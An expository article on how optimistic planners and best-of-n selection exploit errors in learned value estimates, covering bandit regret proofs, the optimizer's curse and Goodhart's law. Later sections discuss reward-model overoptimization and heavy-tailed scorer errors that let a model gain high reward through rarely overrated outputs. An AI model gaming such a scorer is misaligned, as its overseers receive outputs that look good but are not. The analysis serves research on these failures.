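# How optimistic planners exploit errors in learned value estimates when confidence bounds are loose or wrong

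## Value estimates, confidence bounds and optimistic planning

An optimistic planner is a decision procedure that assigns each available action the highest value the evidence still allows, then takes the action with the highest assigned value. The idea belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards what to do. Suppose a news website must pick a headline for each of 10,000 visitors. It has shown headline A to 2,000 of them, and 60 per cent clicked. It has shown headline B to only 100, and 45 per cent clicked. A has the higher average, but B's click rate is less certain because fewer visitors have seen that headline. A statistician who wanted to be almost certain might put the upper limit on the click rate at 88 per cent for B and 70 per cent for A. An optimistic planner would therefore show B to the next visitor.

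If B is the weaker headline, further showings will lower its limit, and the site will have lost a few clicks. If B is better than it looks, the site gains on most of the visitors still to come. Problems arise when the 88 per cent figure is wrong or far higher than the data warrant, or when nobody counts the clicks.

### Actions, rewards and regret

An action is anything the planner can choose, such as a headline, a medical treatment, a motor command or a whole plan of many steps. The reward is the number the planner receives after acting, which in the headline example is 1 for a click and 0 for none. An action's true value is the average reward it would bring if it were repeated forever. Nobody observes this value, so the planner uses a value estimate, a learned prediction of how much reward the action will bring. In the headline example, the estimate is the average of past clicks. In larger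 problems, a neural network produces the estimate, even for actions that nobody has tried.

Sometimes the value estimate comes from a scorer, a learned model that rates finished candidates. Scorers include reward models, which are trained on people's preferences between answers, and verifiers, which are trained to predict whether a solution is correct. A planner that generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score is using the score as a value estimate, so errors in the score can change which answer it keeps.

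The multi-armed bandit is the simplest setting for studying this problem. It is named after a gambler facing several slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines it with K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the algorithm picks one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, which is fixed and unknown to the algorithm. The algorithm does not observe the rewards the other arms would have given.

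Regret is the reward an algorithm loses by not knowing which arm is best. It equals T times the true value of the best arm, minus the sum of the true values of the arms the algorithm chose. If the only headlines are A, with a true value of 0.60, and B, with a true value of 0.45, the 100 showings of B add 100 × 0.15 = 15 clicks of regret.

Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid, as a small example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows. One arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. A greedy algorithm tries each arm once and then always chooses the one with the highest estimate. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its only trial. Its estimate is then zero, the algorithm never tries it again, and regret grows by 0.25 every round. Foster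 and Rakhlin attribute this failure to missing feedback. If the algorithm saw every arm's reward in every round, later rewards would soon outweigh the unlucky first one.

In a bandit problem, pulling an arm changes only what the algorithm knows. In a Markov decision process, the standard model for robots and games, an action also changes the state of the world, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) define the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected sum of later rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor for every step of delay. They use "planning" only for computing the best course of action from known probabilities and rewards. A planner that has to learn these runs the same computation on estimates, so an error in the estimated value of a distant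 state affects the estimate for every action that leads there. If the discount factor is 0.99 and an action is certain to lead to a particular state fifty steps later, overestimating that state's value by 10 adds about 6 to the action's estimated value.

### One formula for optimism, greed and pessimism

A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit that should contain the true value with a stated high probability. Many planners choose by an index that adds a multiple of the bound's width to the estimate:

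index = estimate + c × √(2 log T / n)

Here n is the number of times the planner has tried the action, T is the total number of rounds, and log is the natural logarithm. Quadrupling n halves the added term. The term grows with T because more rounds give more chances for a fluke, but it grows very slowly.

The multiplier c does two jobs at once. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n of them lies further from the true value than c × √(2 log T / n) with probability at most 2/T^(4c²). With T at 10,000, that is 2 in ten thousand million million when c is 1, 2 in ten thousand when c is a half, and 1 in 5 when c is a quarter. So a smaller c buys a narrower bound with less confidence. (The inequality assumes that n is fixed in advance, whereas a bandit algorithm's own choices determine it. Slivkins repairs this with an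 extra step and finds that, at c = 1, all the bounds on all the arms hold in every round with probability at least 1 − 2/T².)

The constant c varies between sources. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses √(3 log t / 2n), with the current round t in place of T, which amounts to a c of about 0.87. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025) gives a more general form, with a measure of the reward's variance inside the root and a smaller additional term that shrinks faster as n grows. In that form, c can be read as a measure of how noisy the rewards are, so a designer who sets it below the real noise assumes more certainty than the data support.

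*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) studies a single family of rules of this form in which the multiplier c can be positive, zero or negative. A positive c gives the optimistic choice, the action with the highest upper bound, and the amount it adds is an exploration bonus, a reward for uncertainty. When c is zero, the rule gives the greedy choice. A negative c gives the pessimistic choice, the action with the highest lower bound.

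If the website adds a third headline, C, with 400 showings and a click rate of 63 per cent, the three rules give different results.

| Headline | Times shown | Estimate | Index at c = −1 (lower bound) | Index at c = 1 (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| B | 100 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| C | 400 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.84 |

From the same clicks, a pessimistic planner chooses A, a greedy planner chooses C and an optimistic planner chooses B. The planner prefers B only when c is above roughly 0.84, and A only when c is below about −0.25. Slivkins defends optimism by arguing that an arm can have a high upper bound because its average is good or because its record is short, and that either reason makes it worth trying. B's upper bound is high because its record is short, and the bonus makes up nearly half of its index.

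### Loose bounds and violated bounds

Chen and colleagues want an exploration bonus to produce a "valid, yet tight" upper bound. A bound can be invalid or too loose, and these problems need different fixes.

A loose bound contains the true value but is wider than the data justify. If B's true click rate is 0.48, the interval from 0.02 to 0.88 contains it, but 45 clicks in 100 showings support an interval of about 0.35 to 0.55 at the usual 95 per cent confidence. How much width is too much depends on the confidence the designer needs, and c = 1 gives far more protection against a single fluke than a website would ordinarily need.

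A confidence bound is violated when the true value falls outside the interval. Suppose all 100 showings went to loyal subscribers on a Sunday morning, and only 25 per cent of readers at large would click. The interval from 0.35 to 0.55 is then valid for Sunday subscribers but wrong for the whole audience. This violation is upward because the interval lies above the true value, so the planner overrates the headline. If 70 per cent of readers at large would click, the violation is downward and the planner underrates the headline.

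An optimistic planner ranks actions by the upper ends of their intervals, so a loose interval and an upward violation can both make an action rank too high. With more data, the loose interval narrows around the correct value, 0.48. If the site keeps testing on Sundays, the violated interval narrows around the wrong value. After 2,500 such showings with the same click rate, it would run from about 0.43 to 0.47 and still exclude the true value. A downward violation can be worse, because the planner may stop choosing the action and so never collect the data that would correct the estimate.

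Some violations happen by chance, since a 95 per cent interval is designed to miss one time in twenty. More persistent violations have causes that the index formula leaves out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses a standard division of a trained model's shortfall into three parts. Estimation error comes from having finite data, optimization error from training that stops short of the best fit, and approximation error from the model being unable to represent the true answer, which bandit theorists call misspecification. The term √(2 log T / n) allows only for estimation error, and it shrinks as n grows whether or not the other two errors do.

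### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the idea a form that suits planners. There is a goal, which the decision maker cannot see directly, and a proxy that tracks it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing the proxy destroys the statistical relationship between the two. For a planner the goal is the true value and the proxy is the value estimate, or the upper bound built on it. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants:

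- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for high noise.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the decision maker's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, makes the proxy misleading.

Regressional and extremal effects matter most for optimistic planning because they require only selection among uncertain options. The regressional effect causes the optimizer's curse, in which the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest of the four effects to correct, since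 a Bayesian can discount a high estimate by the right amount. These claims can both be true, because someone who knows the size of the noise can allow for the gap between estimate and value even though it never goes away.

Extremal effects can't be managed in the same way. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways these effects arise. The learned relationship may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may follow a different rule at more extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds above its design limit.

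The other two variants, causal and adversarial, play a smaller part in the evidence on learned scorers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies heavy optimization against a learned reward model, predicts that the causal variant will look like the regressional one in its experiments. If long answers tend to be good because they are informative, the reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high reward then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper leaves out the adversarial variant on the grounds that its 2022 models were too weak to game a scorer deliberately, and notes that its results might not hold once models can.

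An exploration bonus makes the extremal kind more likely. A greedy planner tries unfamiliar actions only when their estimated values happen to be high, whereas an optimistic planner adds the largest bonus to the actions tried least, which are often those where the learned model has to extrapolate.

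## Why optimism works when the bounds hold

When every confidence bound holds, there is a short proof that an optimistic planner loses only a limited amount of reward to mistakes, even though giving the largest bonus to the least-tried actions seems likely to cause them.

### The most a single choice can lose

Suppose the true click rates of the three headlines are 0.60 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.62 for C. All three lie inside their intervals at c = 1. The optimistic planner shows B, although C is the best headline. Foster and Rakhlin bound the loss from such a choice by replacing one term at a time with a larger one. In the table, v is an action's true value, and U and L are its upper and lower bounds.

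| Quantity | Headline example | Why it is at least as large as the row above |
|---|---|---|
| v(best) − v(chosen), the loss | 0.62 − 0.48 = 0.14 | |
| U(best) − v(chosen) | 0.84 − 0.48 = 0.36 | Validity: the best action's true value is no higher than its upper bound |
| U(chosen) − v(chosen) | 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.40 | Choice rule: no action has a higher upper bound than the chosen one |
| U(chosen) − L(chosen), the width | 0.88 − 0.02 = 0.86 | Validity: the chosen action's true value is no lower than its lower bound |

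So the loss in a round is at most the width of the chosen action's interval. The proof relies on two bounds being valid, the best action's upper bound and the chosen action's lower bound. The step between them only restates the planner's rule, so it holds even if the bounds are wrong. If C's interval lay wholly below its true rate, or B's wholly above, one of the two required bounds would be invalid and the loss could exceed the width.

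Only two of the six bounds matter in any one round, but nobody knows in advance which headline is best, so the usual proofs require every bound to hold in every round. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, also account for failed bounds. Expected regret is at most the expected sum of the widths, plus the largest possible loss in a round times T times the probability that any bound ever fails. For the headlines at c = 1, that probability is at most 2/T², so with 10,000 visitors the extra term is at most 0.0002 clicks. With a failure probability of 5 per cent, it would be 500 clicks, which is why bandit algorithms use much higher confidence levels than the usual 95 per cent.

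Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh prove nearly the same inequality for Thompson sampling, which adds no bonus. Thompson sampling draws one set of action values at random, favoring sets that are more likely given the data, and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. If the planner's starting beliefs are right, the drawn values and the true values have the same probability distribution given the data. The chosen action's upper bound therefore equals the best action's upper bound on average. The choice-rule step then holds on average instead of in every round, and the failure term doubles.

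### How a disappointing choice corrects itself

The width in the last row of the table is for the chosen action, which is about to be tried again. Foster and Rakhlin describe two cases. If the chosen action is nearly as good as the best one, the planner loses little. If it is much worse, its interval must have been wide. A wide interval means few trials, and each new trial narrows it, so large losses cannot continue for long. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) similarly argues that if the chosen action turns out to be poor, its value estimate was too optimistic, and the planner learns from the result.

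A greedy planner's loss is at most the error in the chosen action's estimate plus the error in the best action's estimate, and new trials of the chosen action reduce only the first error. In the two-armed example, a greedy algorithm gives up on the better arm after a single reward of 0. An optimistic planner with c = 1 and T = 10,000 returns to that arm in the fourth round, because the better arm's index is still 4.3 after the bad result, while the safe arm's index drops from 4.8 to 3.5 after its second trial.

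Adding up the widths gives a limit on total regret. At c = 1, an action with k earlier trials has an interval of width 2√(2 log T / k). The sum of 1/√k for k from 1 to n is at most 2√n, so n trials of one action contribute at most 4√(2 log T) × √n. With A actions sharing T rounds, the total is largest when each action receives T/A of them. This gives

regret ≤ 4√(2AT log T) + A,

where the final A covers the first trial of each action. Foster and Rakhlin obtain the same rate, √(AT) times a slowly growing logarithmic factor. They also show that every algorithm has regret of order √(AT) on some bandit problem, so no method can do much better in the worst case.

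For three headlines and 10,000 visitors, the formula limits the loss to about 2,970 clicks, or 0.30 per visitor. That limit is useless here, since even showing B to everyone would lose only 0.14 per visitor. With a million visitors, the limit falls to 0.036 per visitor. Average loss is guaranteed to go to zero, but the limit can take a long time to become informative. It still grows more slowly than the bound for a simple alternative, which chooses greedily in most rounds and at random in a small share of them. Foster and Rakhlin's bound for that method grows as T^(2/3), because the method keeps testing actions that the data have already ruled out.

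A tighter limit uses an action's gap, the difference between its true value and the best action's. The planner can choose an action only while the width of its confidence interval is at least as large as its gap, which allows about 8 log T / gap² trials. For B, with a gap of 0.14, that is about 3,760 showings and 526 lost clicks. This limit assumes that B's estimate is as high as its bounds allow. If the estimate stays near 0.48, B's upper bound falls below C's true rate after about 940 showings, and the planner stops showing B. A's gap is only 0.02, so the formula gives no useful limit, but showing A to all 10,000 visitors would lose only 200 clicks.

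Because the limit on B grows with log T, raising the number of visitors from 10,000 to a million increases that limit by only 50%. So regret grows logarithmically when the gaps are fixed. The √T rate applies to the worst case, in which the gaps are just small enough that the planner can barely tell the actions apart before the rounds run out.

### Many algorithms, one proof

The December 2025 note *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* turns the logarithmic argument into a single theorem. Its main condition is that, with high probability, each action's estimate stays within a stated radius of the true value at every number of trials n up to T. The radius, half the width of the interval, must shrink roughly as 1/√n. One lemma gives the number of trials needed to bring the radius below a quarter of the action's gap. Another shows that, after that many trials, the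 planner could choose the action only if that action's estimate or the best action's estimate were wrong by at least a quarter of the gap.

The note then rules out both errors because the bounds hold, but this does not follow for the best action. If the planner has rarely tried that action, its estimate can be far from the truth and still lie within a wide radius. The central inequality repairs the proof. It shows that a chosen action's gap is at most twice its radius, so the planner cannot choose an action whose radius is below a quarter of its gap, however poor the best action's estimate is.

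With that repair, the theorem covers the standard upper-confidence algorithm, UCB, and several relatives that differ mainly in how they calculate the radius. UCB-V measures the variance of the rewards and narrows its bounds when the variance is small. A headline that 1 per cent of visitors click has a variance of about 0.01, compared with a maximum of 0.25, so the limit on wasted showings falls about 25-fold when the gap is small. Linear UCB predicts an action's value from its features, and GP-UCB predicts it from the results of similar actions. The theorem applies to both when the number of actions is finite. The note also sketches extensions to rewards with occasional extreme values, and to estimates that use bias-corrected predictions from a machine-learning model. It leaves out bandits with adversarial rewards, and contextual bandits, in which the gap between two actions can change with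 each visitor.

Valid optimism is sufficient for a good regret rate but not necessary. Güçlü, Bose and Birge (2026), in *A Unified Optimism-Agnostic Framework for Linear Bandits over Spherical Action Sets*, study problems in which each action is a direction in space and its value depends on how closely it matches a hidden direction. They split the loss into a part due to error in the estimated best direction and a part due to moving away from that direction to learn more. If both parts shrink fast enough, regret grows no faster than √T times a logarithmic factor, whether or not the planner is optimistic. In their experiments, a version of UCB with bounds too narrow to guarantee optimism had regret similar to Thompson sampling's.

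Optimism is also not always the best method. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *The End of Optimism?* shows that in linear bandits no algorithm based on optimism or Thompson sampling reaches the best possible long-run rate, and that such algorithms can be arbitrarily far from it. One limitation is that an optimistic planner won't take a clearly poor action once its upper bound is too low, even if that action would reveal a lot about the others.

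### Planning over a set of possible models

When actions have lasting effects, the planner is uncertain about a whole model of how each action changes the state and what rewards follow. Osband and Van Roy describe the standard method for problems that come in episodes, such as repeated attempts at a task from a fixed starting point. Before each episode, the planner collects all the models that fit its data well enough. It then searches for the combination of one of these models and a policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that has the highest value. The planner follows that policy for the episode and adds the results to its data.

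The loss splits into two parts:

loss = (best achievable value − value the planner expects) + (value the planner expects − value it gets)

Suppose the best policy would earn a planner 10 on average, but the planner chooses a policy that it expects to earn 14 and that actually earns 9. The loss is 10 − 9 = 1, which can be split into (10 − 14) + (14 − 9). If the true model is in the set the planner chooses from, the first part is never positive, because the planner could have picked the true model and its best policy. The loss is then at most the second part, the amount by which the planner overrates its policy. Following that policy produces data about the states where the overestimate arises.

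Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, for a broad class of model sets, searching for the best model is equivalent to using one estimated model and adding a suitable exploration bonus to the value of each action in each state. When the true model is in the set, regret is at most the sum of the bonuses along the path the planner actually takes, plus a similar sum for errors in the other direction and a term for chance. The bound is again a sum of widths, with a path in place of a single action.

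UCB-VI, an algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, estimates transition probabilities by counting what happened after each action. It then works backwards from the last step of the episode, adding a bonus that shrinks as 1/√n for an action taken n times in a given state and step. With S states, A actions in each state, H steps per episode and T episodes, its regret grows as HS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, when the total reward in an episode is at most 1. Even with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, this falls below the trivial limit of one unit per episode only after 10,000 episodes.

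### The four conditions

The argument depends on valid bounds, feedback on the chosen action, survivable mistakes and a model able to represent the truth. Valid bounds alone guarantee very little. For example, an interval from 0 to 1 always contains a click rate, but the central inequality then only limits the loss to at most 1. The bounds must also narrow as data arrive, and any excess width weakens the guarantee.

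The intervals narrow because the planner gets feedback. If the website stopped counting clicks, B's interval would stay 0.86 wide and B would keep the highest upper bound, so the planner would show B to all 10,000 visitors and lose 1,400 clicks. The inequality would still hold for every visitor, but the widths would add up to 8,600.

The proof also assumes that a mistake causes a limited loss and that the planner then gets another chance. This is true of a bandit, where one poor choice loses at most one round's reward, and of tasks that restart after each episode. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse planners that must recover without a restart. They define a world's diameter, D, as the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, using the best policy for that trip. Their bound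 on the algorithm's regret grows as DS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, where T now counts individual steps. If recovery can take ten times as long, the guarantee is ten times weaker. If a robot can fall into a pit and never get out, D is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies.

Whether a model can represent the truth depends on how the planner generalises. Separate averages for each headline can match any set of click rates. A planner that predicts clicks from a headline's wording starts with a set of candidate functions, which has to include the true one. Foster and Rakhlin's method keeps every candidate whose total squared error on past data is close to that of the best fit. With 1,000 candidates, allowing an excess error of about 79 keeps the true function in the set with 95 per cent probability, but only if it was there at the start. When no candidate is exactly right, optimism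 can lose a fixed amount per round indefinitely. *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* sketches an exception for linear models in which the error for each action is less than half the gap between its value and the best action's. Such a model has no error at the best action, and its other errors are too small to make a worse action look better than the best one.

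## Why choosing the highest estimate favours overestimated actions

A planner tends to overrate the action it picks, even if its model can represent the truth and its estimates are right on average for every action. An estimate is usually high partly because the action is good and partly because the error is upward. Choosing the highest estimate favours both, so the chosen action's error is more likely to be upward than downward.

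### The optimizer's curse

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), three options are all worth exactly 0. Each estimate equals the true value plus independent noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate averages 0, but the largest of the three averages 0.85. The chosen option is still worth 0, so the expected disappointment (its estimate minus its true value) is 0.85.

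Ben-Haim's short proof covers the general case. Write e for an option's estimate and v for its true value. Then

e(chosen) − v(chosen) ≥ e(chosen) − v(best) ≥ e(best) − v(best).

The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher than the best option's true value. Disappointment, the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the error in the best option's estimate. If the estimates are unbiased, that error averages zero, so the expected disappointment cannot be negative. It is positive whenever noise sometimes leads the planner to choose a worse option. This holds even if the errors are not normal or independent.

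With equal true values and independent normal noise, disappointment grows with the number of options, n. It is 0.56σ for two options, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten, where σ is the noise's standard deviation. The chance that one error exceeds x standard deviations falls approximately as e^(−x²/2), so the largest of n errors should lie near the point where n × e^(−x²/2) equals 1, which gives a disappointment of about σ√(2 log n). This formula is somewhat too high at practical sizes, giving 2.15σ for ten options and 5.26σ for a million, where the exact figure is about 4.86σ. Going from ten options to a million therefore only roughly triples the disappointment, but even ten options can matter. If a website shows ten headlines 100 times each, and every headline has a true click rate of 50 per cent, the winner's measured rate will average nearly 58 per cent.

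Choosing the highest estimate leads to less disappointment when the estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three-quarters of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If the two errors always match, the average disappointment is zero. Analysts comparing several ways to develop an oil field may have shared errors like these, because all their estimates depend on the same guess about how much oil is there.

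Differences between the true values also reduce the overestimate, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated the choice among three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced these results after a reader found an error in the simulation. The figures for equal options, including the 0.85, did not change.

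| Gap between options (Δ) | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option | Corrected figure minus 2006 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The 2006 figures match the middle expression in Ben-Haim's proof, which subtracts the best option's value instead of the chosen option's. The last column is therefore the average regret from a single choice. When Δ is 1, the decision maker picks an inferior option 27 per cent of the time and loses 0.32 on average.

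### Disappointment without harm

The first row of the table shows the difference between disappointment and regret most clearly. When all three options are equally good, disappointment is greatest, but regret is zero because no other choice would have done better. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, noting that the optimizer's decision need not be bad even though a naive estimate of its outcome is too high. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, treats the two as separate targets and finds that the best statistical correction depends on which one the decision maker cares about.

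If every estimate has independent normal noise of the same size, and nothing else favours one action over another, the action with the highest estimate is still the best choice. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The best guess for any action's true value is then half its estimate. With ten actions, the highest estimate averages 2.18 and the chosen action's true value averages 1.09. The planner gets half the value it expected, but still does better than picking at random, which would average 0. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise expect selecting on a noisy measure to improve results on the true goal.

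When all the estimates are equally noisy, an exploration bonus does not change their order, because it adds the same amount to each one.

### Harm from unequal noise

Choosing the highest estimate is likely to cause harm when some estimates are much noisier than others, because the actions with the noisiest estimates are the most likely to have extreme ones. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularized Smith and Winkler's result, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. The labels on the other nine are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die and range from 36 to 60, but each of these boxes contains 45 coins. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the accurately labelled box holds.

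Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a more extreme example. Five good actions are worth 10 each, and their estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 2. Five bad actions are worth −20 each, with a noise standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate among the good actions averages 12.3 and varies little. A single bad action's estimate falls below 12.3 with probability 0.627, so all five do with probability 0.627⁵, or about 0.097. A greedy planner therefore picks a bad action about 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for rules that add or subtract a multiple of the standard deviation.

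| Rule | Chance of picking a bad action | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate plus one standard deviation | 99.9% | −20.0 |
| Estimate alone (greedy) | 90.3% | −17.1 |
| Random choice | 50% | −5.0 |
| Estimate minus one standard deviation | 39.7% | −1.9 |
| Estimate minus two standard deviations | 5.5% | 8.4 |

Choosing the action with the highest estimate does much worse than picking at random. That estimate averages about 99, which is around 116 more than the average true value of the chosen action. Adding an optimism bonus makes the choice slightly worse still, because the bonus is 100 for each bad action and only 2 for each good one. A planner that could try the actions repeatedly would learn from these choices, but one that chooses only once takes the loss without being able to use what it learns.

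The pessimistic rules succeed because their noise figures are correct. If the planner used a noise figure of 10 for the bad actions instead of the correct 100, subtracting two standard deviations would lower their estimates by only 20. The planner would still pick a bad action about 85 per cent of the time.

### Errors with heavy tails

Equal noise can also fail to protect the choice when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) adds an independent error to each true value and keeps only the options whose total exceeds a threshold. Under a normal distribution, extremes become rare so quickly that less than 1 per cent of the cases at least four standard deviations above the mean lie above five. A very high total is therefore most likely to combine a fairly high value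 with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, it is more likely to come from a single extreme draw, which is usually an error if errors have the heavier tail.

Suppose a planner scores candidate answers whose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scorer adds normal noise with the same standard deviation. One answer in 1,000 also has a flaw, unrelated to its quality, that adds a bonus to its score. These bonuses are so large and variable that the answer with the largest bonus always gets the highest score.

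| Answers searched | Chance that at least one has the flaw | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The quality of the highest-scoring answer peaks when the planner searches about 130 answers. Searching more raises the score but lowers the quality, until the chosen answer is no better than one picked at random.

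*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected actions approaches the average without selection as the selection threshold rises. If the errors have tails lighter than any exponential curve and true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit. Developers often penalize a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, but this does not remove the difference between the two cases. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score at almost no penalty by very rarely producing an enormously overrated answer.

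"Catastrophic" here means only that selection achieves nothing. When readers of Thomas and Kwa's post objected to the word, Thomas and Kwa replied that independent error cannot push the average true value below its starting point. Error that depends on the true value can push it lower. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which true values are positive and average 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable options. In one setting of the example, options with estimates above 20 have an average true value of about 1/400, far below the average of 1 for a random pick.

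Even when errors have light tails, choosing options with higher estimates may stop raising the true value if the errors depend on it. Thomas and Kwa's discussion includes a case in which true values have a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have no error. If every option had independent errors of that size, selection would raise the average true value without limit. Here, the best options have no upward errors to raise their estimates, so almost every very high estimate comes from the middle group and the average true value can't rise much above 1. The discussion puts the limit at 0, but selection still favours the top of the middle group.

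There is little evidence on whether real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open-source reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. On 16,000 texts from a language model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on random strings were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring strings reached only 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for ordinary text. These results suggest light tails for those models. But Kwa and colleagues measured scores rather than errors, and they think real errors probably depend on the true values.

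### Goodhart's Curse and the objections to it

Yudkowsky uses the term "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law in an AI system that acts on a learned proxy for human values. Even if the proxy is unbiased for each action considered separately, a search for the highest score will favour actions whose scores are too high. This happens even if the system is not looking for loopholes, and a more capable system will find larger errors because it searches more actions.

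Learning removes only some of these errors. Suppose developers tell a system to do whatever people will approve of. More data will correct its overestimates of approval, but people will still approve of some things that are not good for them. As the system becomes less uncertain about approval, it will choose those things with more confidence. Yudkowsky expects attempts to make the system cautious to have the same problem, since a wide search can also find errors in its uncertainty estimates.

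Normal distributions supply the simplest counterexample to a general law of this kind. If values and errors are independent and normal, the action with the highest score is still the best choice, however hard the planner searches. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend this to errors that depend on the values. Let a be the variance of the true values, b the variance of the errors and c their covariance. At high thresholds, each unit added to the threshold raises the average true value by

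(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is positive whenever true values vary more than errors do. The correlation between score and value among the selected options still falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, so a developer who checked only the top-scoring options might wrongly conclude that the score had stopped working. If a is 1, b is 4 and c is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so stricter selection lowers the true value even though everything is normally distributed.

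*All I know is Goodhart* (Armstrong, 2019) defends maximizing a proxy on different grounds. Suppose the planner knows that the proxy is wrong but considers every possible error as likely as its opposite. The errors then cancel in the planner's calculation of expected value, so the proxy is the best thing to maximize. Armstrong does not think that this describes the cases people worry about. A factory that maximizes straight pieces of metal as a proxy for nails will probably end up with fewer nails. A planner who expects this failure already knows something about the direction of the error and should maximize a corrected proxy.

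It is less clear how much this knowledge helps. One reader noted that ruling out one bad plan may lead the planner to choose another with a different flaw, unless the designer knows how the errors in the two plans' estimates are related. Another showed that the right point to stop maximizing a proxy depends on facts the proxy leaves out. If two goods compete for the same resources and the proxy counts only one, maximizing the proxy can help at first and then do harm once the resources run short.

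Maier and colleagues argue that real errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they want a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. Their case for a limit is stronger than their claim about real errors, because not knowing the shape of the errors is a good reason for caution but does not make the worst shape likely. The limited evidence from reward models suggests otherwise. The theorems suggest measuring how thick the tail of the errors is and whether the largest errors fall on poor actions.

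### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior, a description of how true values vary before the estimates come in. When the prior and the noise are both normal, the rule is

adjusted estimate = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

where w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance. Statisticians call this shrinkage. A precise estimate hardly moves, while a very noisy one moves nearly all the way to the prior mean. The planner then chooses the action with the highest adjusted estimate.

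If the prior and the noise figures are right, this adjustment removes the optimizer's curse completely. The adjusted estimate is the average true value over all situations in which the planner would see the same data. The planner's choice depends only on those data, so choosing the highest estimate adds no bias.

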